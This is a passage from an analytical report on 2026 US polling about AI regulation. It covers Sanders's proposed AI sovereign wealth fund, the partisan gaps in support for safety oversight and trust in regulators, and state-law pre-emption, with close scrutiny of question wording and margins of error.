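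These results suggest that many Americans side with whoever is imposing restraint, whether that is the government overruling a company that would release something dangerous or a company refusing a government that would use its product dangerously. This is an inference from separate polls with different wordings, and Verasight doesn't break down its results by party, so it is unclear whether Republicans and Democrats reason alike. A direct test would ask two versions of a question that names the Defense Production Act, differing only in what the company had to hand over.

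### A public share of AI companies

Owning part of a company is another way to influence it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares (Fortune, 2026). The shares would go into a public fund, worth an estimated $7 trillion, that would pay citizens an annual dividend (The Online Citizen, *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms*, 2026).

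Verasight ran its June survey on the day the bill was introduced and the day after. It asked whether people supported legislation requiring AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". A random half of the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed this, and the other half read that Sanders had.

| Response | "A Senator" (849 people) | Sanders (841 people) |
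|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it, so the name made little difference overall. The polls on Biden's order did not include this kind of experiment. After allowing for weighting, the margin of error on a comparison between the two halves of the sample is a little over 5 points, so the drop could be chance. The 8-point fall in mild support is less likely to be chance. Sanders's name may have pushed some people towards firmer views, for or against.

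TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* presents the 69% as the view of all 1,690 respondents, although only half of them saw that version of the question. Verasight's question mentioned none of the main objections the article lists, which are that the plan would seize private property, discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. It also gave no reason to support the fund and no "not sure" option, so people who had never considered the idea had to take a side. Many of them presumably chose one of the two "somewhat" answers.

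A large majority accepts sharing the industry's wealth, but fewer people pick such a policy when they can choose among several. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July poll in which 1,000 adults could select any of seven ideas they wanted policymakers to adopt. The most popular, at 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans, while 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. That tax is milder than Sanders's policy because it would not change who owns the companies.

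### Owning a company and running it

A shareholder receives part of a company's profits and gains if its value rises, but private managers still run the business. If the government operated an AI company, officials would appoint the managers and could decide which models to train, when to release them and who could use them. A fund with nonvoting shares could own half of a company's stock and have none of these powers.

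Sanders's fund would fall between the two. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's half of the shares, and if every share carried one vote, it could block any decision that needed a majority. Control is part of the purpose, as Sanders argues in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Verasight's respondents read nothing about votes or a commission, and many may have pictured a fund that only collects money. The 69% is therefore good evidence of support for public ownership but weak evidence of support for public control.

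Americans had also accepted a smaller government stake on other terms. When the Trump administration took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported a Plymouth Union Public Research poll in which 62% thought the government "should have a stake" in national-security firms that receive taxpayer support. In that question, ownership was a return on public money, whereas Sanders would take the shares as a tax.

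In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) propose government ownership of both companies if investors abandon them. They argue that public models could be guided by democratic values instead of corporate profits.

Only one of these polls asked directly about nationalisation, and it covered only Democratic voters. *Popularist Public Ownership* (Phillips, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey by the Center for Strategic Politics, which asked about "public ownership and operation" of several industries. Large majorities supported it for healthcare and the electrical grid, and a slight majority for railways. For AI, Phillips writes only that far more voters were in favour than against, which suggests that support fell short of half and many were unsure. Phillips commissioned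 the poll and urges Democratic candidates to campaign on nationalisation. The question also combined ownership with operation, so Democrats who wanted a share of the profits but not a government-run AI company could not say so.

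## Do Democrats and Republicans divide as their leaders do?

In 2026 the Trump administration resisted most binding rules for AI developers, while Democrats sponsored most of the strictest bills in Congress. Voters in the two parties were much closer. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation. Majorities in both parties want oversight, but the institute understates their differences when it calls them "negligible".

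### How wide the party gap is

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) report says the survey's widest gap between Democrats and Republicans was 11 percentage points, on export controls. However, AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show five wider gaps on policy questions. In one of these, reported in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans wanted a formal review process before release. AIPI's own comparison of the parties used a different question about formal review, on which Republicans were slightly more favourable than Democrats.

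These are the party results for all eight of AIPI's questions on federal oversight:

| Oversight option | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal review, as for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| A focus on safety review over a focus on opportunity | 74% | 62% | +12 |
| Required over voluntary review | 70% | 62% | +8 |
| Government-led over company-led standards | 67% | 61% | +6 |
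| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| A formal review process before release | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% | −9 |

On average, 70% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans favoured oversight. The survey included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the margin of error on a party gap, for simple random samples, is

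1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/362 + q(1 − q)/339),

where p and q are the shares of Democrats and Republicans in favour. This gives 6.0 points for mandatory standards and 6.7 for drug-style review, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about seven points. Weighting makes the real margin larger. AIPI reports ±4.2 points for the whole sample, about a third more than the simple formula gives, and the same adjustment raises the margin on a party gap to between 8 and 10 points. Only the two 12-point gaps in the table clearly exceed it.

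Democrats were not ahead on the last three questions in the table. Only those three included the objection that a proposal would give the government too much control or influence. Democrats may have been wary of giving more power to a government led by Trump, since 94% of them disapproved of his performance as president. But the question format could also explain the result, because the last three questions asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, while the other five were forced choices.

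Among the survey's policy questions, Democrats and Republicans differed most when asked to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful systems and no regulation. The ban was supported by 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, a 17-point gap, while 24% of Republicans preferred no regulation. Age sometimes divided voters more than party did. For example, 74% of voters aged 65 and over supported required review, 24 points more than among those under 35.

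Other pollsters found partisan gaps of very different sizes. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan institute that recruits its survey panel at random, asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Tavern Research asked nearly the same question in November 2025 for a poll published as Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). The University of Pennsylvania's survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked how much the government had done so far.

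| When | View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Worried that government will regulate AI too little | 64% | 55% | McClain and colleagues |
| Nov 2025 | Worried that government will regulate AI too little | 71% | 62% | Demand Progress |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| May 2026 | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% | Balara |
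| Sept 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Oct 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was widest, at 24 and 22 points, on questions about how things were going. Some Republicans may have avoided saying the government had done too little because that meant criticising Trump's government. The gaps were smaller on questions about what should happen, though the 13-point gap in October 2026 was not negligible.

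AI is nonetheless unusual among subjects of regulation in how little it divides Democrats and Republicans. In the November 2025 poll, 65% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans worried that there would be too little regulation of business in general, a gap of 40 points. Among the same respondents, the gap on AI was 9 points.

### Wanting rules and trusting the regulator

People can want more regulation and still doubt that the government will do it well. Pew measured that doubt under both presidents. Its trend, in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), gives the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly:

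| Little or no confidence in | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, 2024 | 62% | 54% | 70% |
| The government, February 2026 | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Companies, 2024 | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Companies, February 2026 | 59% | 65% | 53% |

The overall figure for the government rose by only five points because the parties moved in opposite directions. The share of Democrats with doubts rose by 20 points, while the share of Republicans with doubts fell by 9. With more than 5,000 adults in each survey, neither change is likely to be due to chance.

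The change of president is the obvious explanation for why Democrats lost much more confidence in the government than in companies. It explains less about Republicans, whose confidence in companies rose nearly as much as their confidence in the government. They may have grown more comfortable with AI. In Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, the share of Republicans who felt more concerned than excited about AI fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%. Among Democrats, it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Biden was president, and then to 51% in June 2025.

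The partisan gap in trust had already reversed by March 2025, two months after Trump took office. In that month's Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than their own country. The question was about trust in "the U.S." and had different answer options, so these figures can't be added to the trend above.

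Holding the White House did not make either party confident. Most Democrats doubted the government's ability under Biden, and most Republicans did under Trump. Two polls with opt-in panels found similar doubts:

- In May 2026, two-thirds of 2,064 adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Most Democrats and independents took that view, and Republicans were divided.
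- In December 2025, 36% of registered voters had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 55% had little or none. Those results come from the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for a group that campaigns against large technology companies.

This distrust helps explain why Americans prefer independent experts as regulators. When Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies.

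### When a question names a party

The party gap on AI grows when a question mentions politicians. Demand Progress, which campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws, asked about the ban twice in its November 2025 poll. In the first question, it referred only to "a bill being proposed in Congress". In the second, it told respondents that Republicans wanted to add the ban to the annual defence bill and that Democrats opposed this, and it gave each party's argument.

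| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? (yes to no) | 57% to 30% | 47% to 41% |
| Should the ban stay out of the defence bill? (yes to no) | 65% to 16% | 32% to 44% |
| Whom to blame if the dispute delays the bill (Republicans to Democrats) | 79% to 8% | 16% to 64% |

Republicans leaned towards state laws on the neutral question and against them once they knew their party's position. The gap between Democratic and Republican support for the states' side widened from 10 points to 33. Part of the change may have come from the new arguments, especially the Republican argument that AI progress is essential to national security. The second question was also about what belongs in a defence bill, and only 1,842 of the 2,257 respondents answered it. The poll therefore suggests that party cues had a strong effect but, unlike Verasight's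 split-sample test of Senator Sanders's name, does not isolate that effect.

Demand Progress also misread its own data. It reported in a press release that 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the ban, but according to the toplines, only people who had called themselves Democrats were asked that question.

Annenberg's survey had a similar result without presenting any policy arguments. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Naming two politicians still produced a far wider gap than any question about AI rules did. The party splits over repealing Biden's order and over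 Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic fit the same pattern.

### What the leaders want

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and his former AI czar, argued for light regulation on Fox News, saying "We've got to let the private sector cook".

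Few Republican voters agree with Sacks. In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 750 of them whether their view was closer to Sacks's line or to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe". Bessent's view drew 71% and Sacks's 12%, according to the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI lobbies for AI safeguards, and it set a slangy slogan against a promise of safety, so the margin is probably inflated. But on the poll's more concrete question, 71% still supported independent testing required by law, while 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% wanted no testing standards.

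Politico, which has no stake in the outcome, found much the same among people who voted for Trump in 2024. In *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), only 13% wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Broad principles are a fairly light form of regulation, so some of the voters who chose them may be close to the administration's position.

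Trump's case appeals most to his voters on competition with China. Those who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first even if China developed faster. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a later Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but they were divided on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, it did not mention falling behind. Its question on shared international standards included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions. Support was lower, at 55%, but the policy was also different.

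Some company leaders now want more regulation than the White House does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Most Republican voters are closer to Amodei than to Sacks on required testing.

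Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models. Two come from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, and the third is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Schiff's would require government approval before an advanced model's release. In ARI's poll, 81% of Republican voters thought the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat. Republicans in Congress are much less willing than their voters to endorse such a power, at least in public. But legislators have to defend a bill's details and costs, and no pollster asked politicians the same questions, so nobody can compare the party gap among leaders with the gap among the public.

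Pew asked 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences the same questions as the public (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Among these experts, 56% expected AI to benefit the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts also worried more about too little regulation than too much, almost the same as the public's six in ten. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would act responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The expert results are unweighted and describe only those who replied, and probably few of them ran a frontier AI company.

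### State laws as a test

Among AI questions, leaders have most often had to take sides on federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, defeated it. Trump and Republican leaders then tried to put a ban on such laws into the defence bill. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) argues that Trump's action against state laws clarified where each party's factions stood on AI. Even so, leaders did not divide neatly by party. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed pre-emption, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, at first declined to take a position.

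Voters in both parties rejected an outright ban in AIPI's June 2026 survey:

| Preferred arrangement | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| States may regulate until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| States may set their own rules | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| States may not regulate AI | 16% | 16% | 20% |

AIPI adds the first two rows and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the first and third rows is just as valid, and shows that 66% either oppose state rules now or would accept an end to them once Congress acts. The 16% is a good measure of support for banning state rules without a federal law to replace them, but not of support for pre-emption in general.

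The parties differed more when Demand Progress asked about a ban on state rules alongside federal ones. In that poll, 46% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats supported a single national standard that states could not exceed, while 38% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported a federal minimum that states could add to. In Politico's poll, both Trump voters (59% to 24%) and Harris voters (51% to 27%) preferred federal to state regulation. Most people seem to want the federal government to lead, but the parties disagree about whether states should be allowed to go further.

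Other polls that found high opposition to pre-emption used narrower or more loaded questions. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 68% of Republicans opposed banning state laws, but its question included a reason to oppose the ban, the possible loss of online protections for children.

The disagreement over federal minimums matters in Congress. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026) attacked a bill by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, for replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling". By December, none of the three major proposals in Transformer's review, including Trahan's own, would have overridden stronger state laws, which suits Democratic voters better than Republican ones.

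### How much voters care

Broad support for regulation may have little political effect if voters care more about other issues. In October 2026, 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address, according to Navigator Research. More chose inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). But the share choosing AI had tripled from 7% in December 2025, the fastest growth of any issue in the survey, and was level with the shares choosing crime and taxes.

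Demand Progress asked people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported a ban on state AI laws. Among Republicans, 40% said less likely and 35% said more likely, so a Republican member would have risked little by backing the ban. Such questions probably exaggerate the effect on votes, because they make people think about one issue in isolation.

Neither party owns the issue yet. Three polls in September 2026 disagreed about which one voters trusted more:

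- Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- Democrats had a significant advantage in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.
- AP-NORC found a tie, with 23% trusting Democrats more, 21% trusting Republicans more and 39% trusting neither.

The AP-NORC poll let people answer "neither", which probably gives the most realistic picture of voters with weak opinions. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

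Many Republicans also seem unsure what Trump's AI policy is. *Trump and AI* (2026), a set of toplines that names no sponsor, reports a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Most Republicans (73%) put safety ahead of innovation. When asked which Trump put first, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety, and 30% did not know. More than half therefore did not identify Trump's preference for innovation, which most Republicans do not share.
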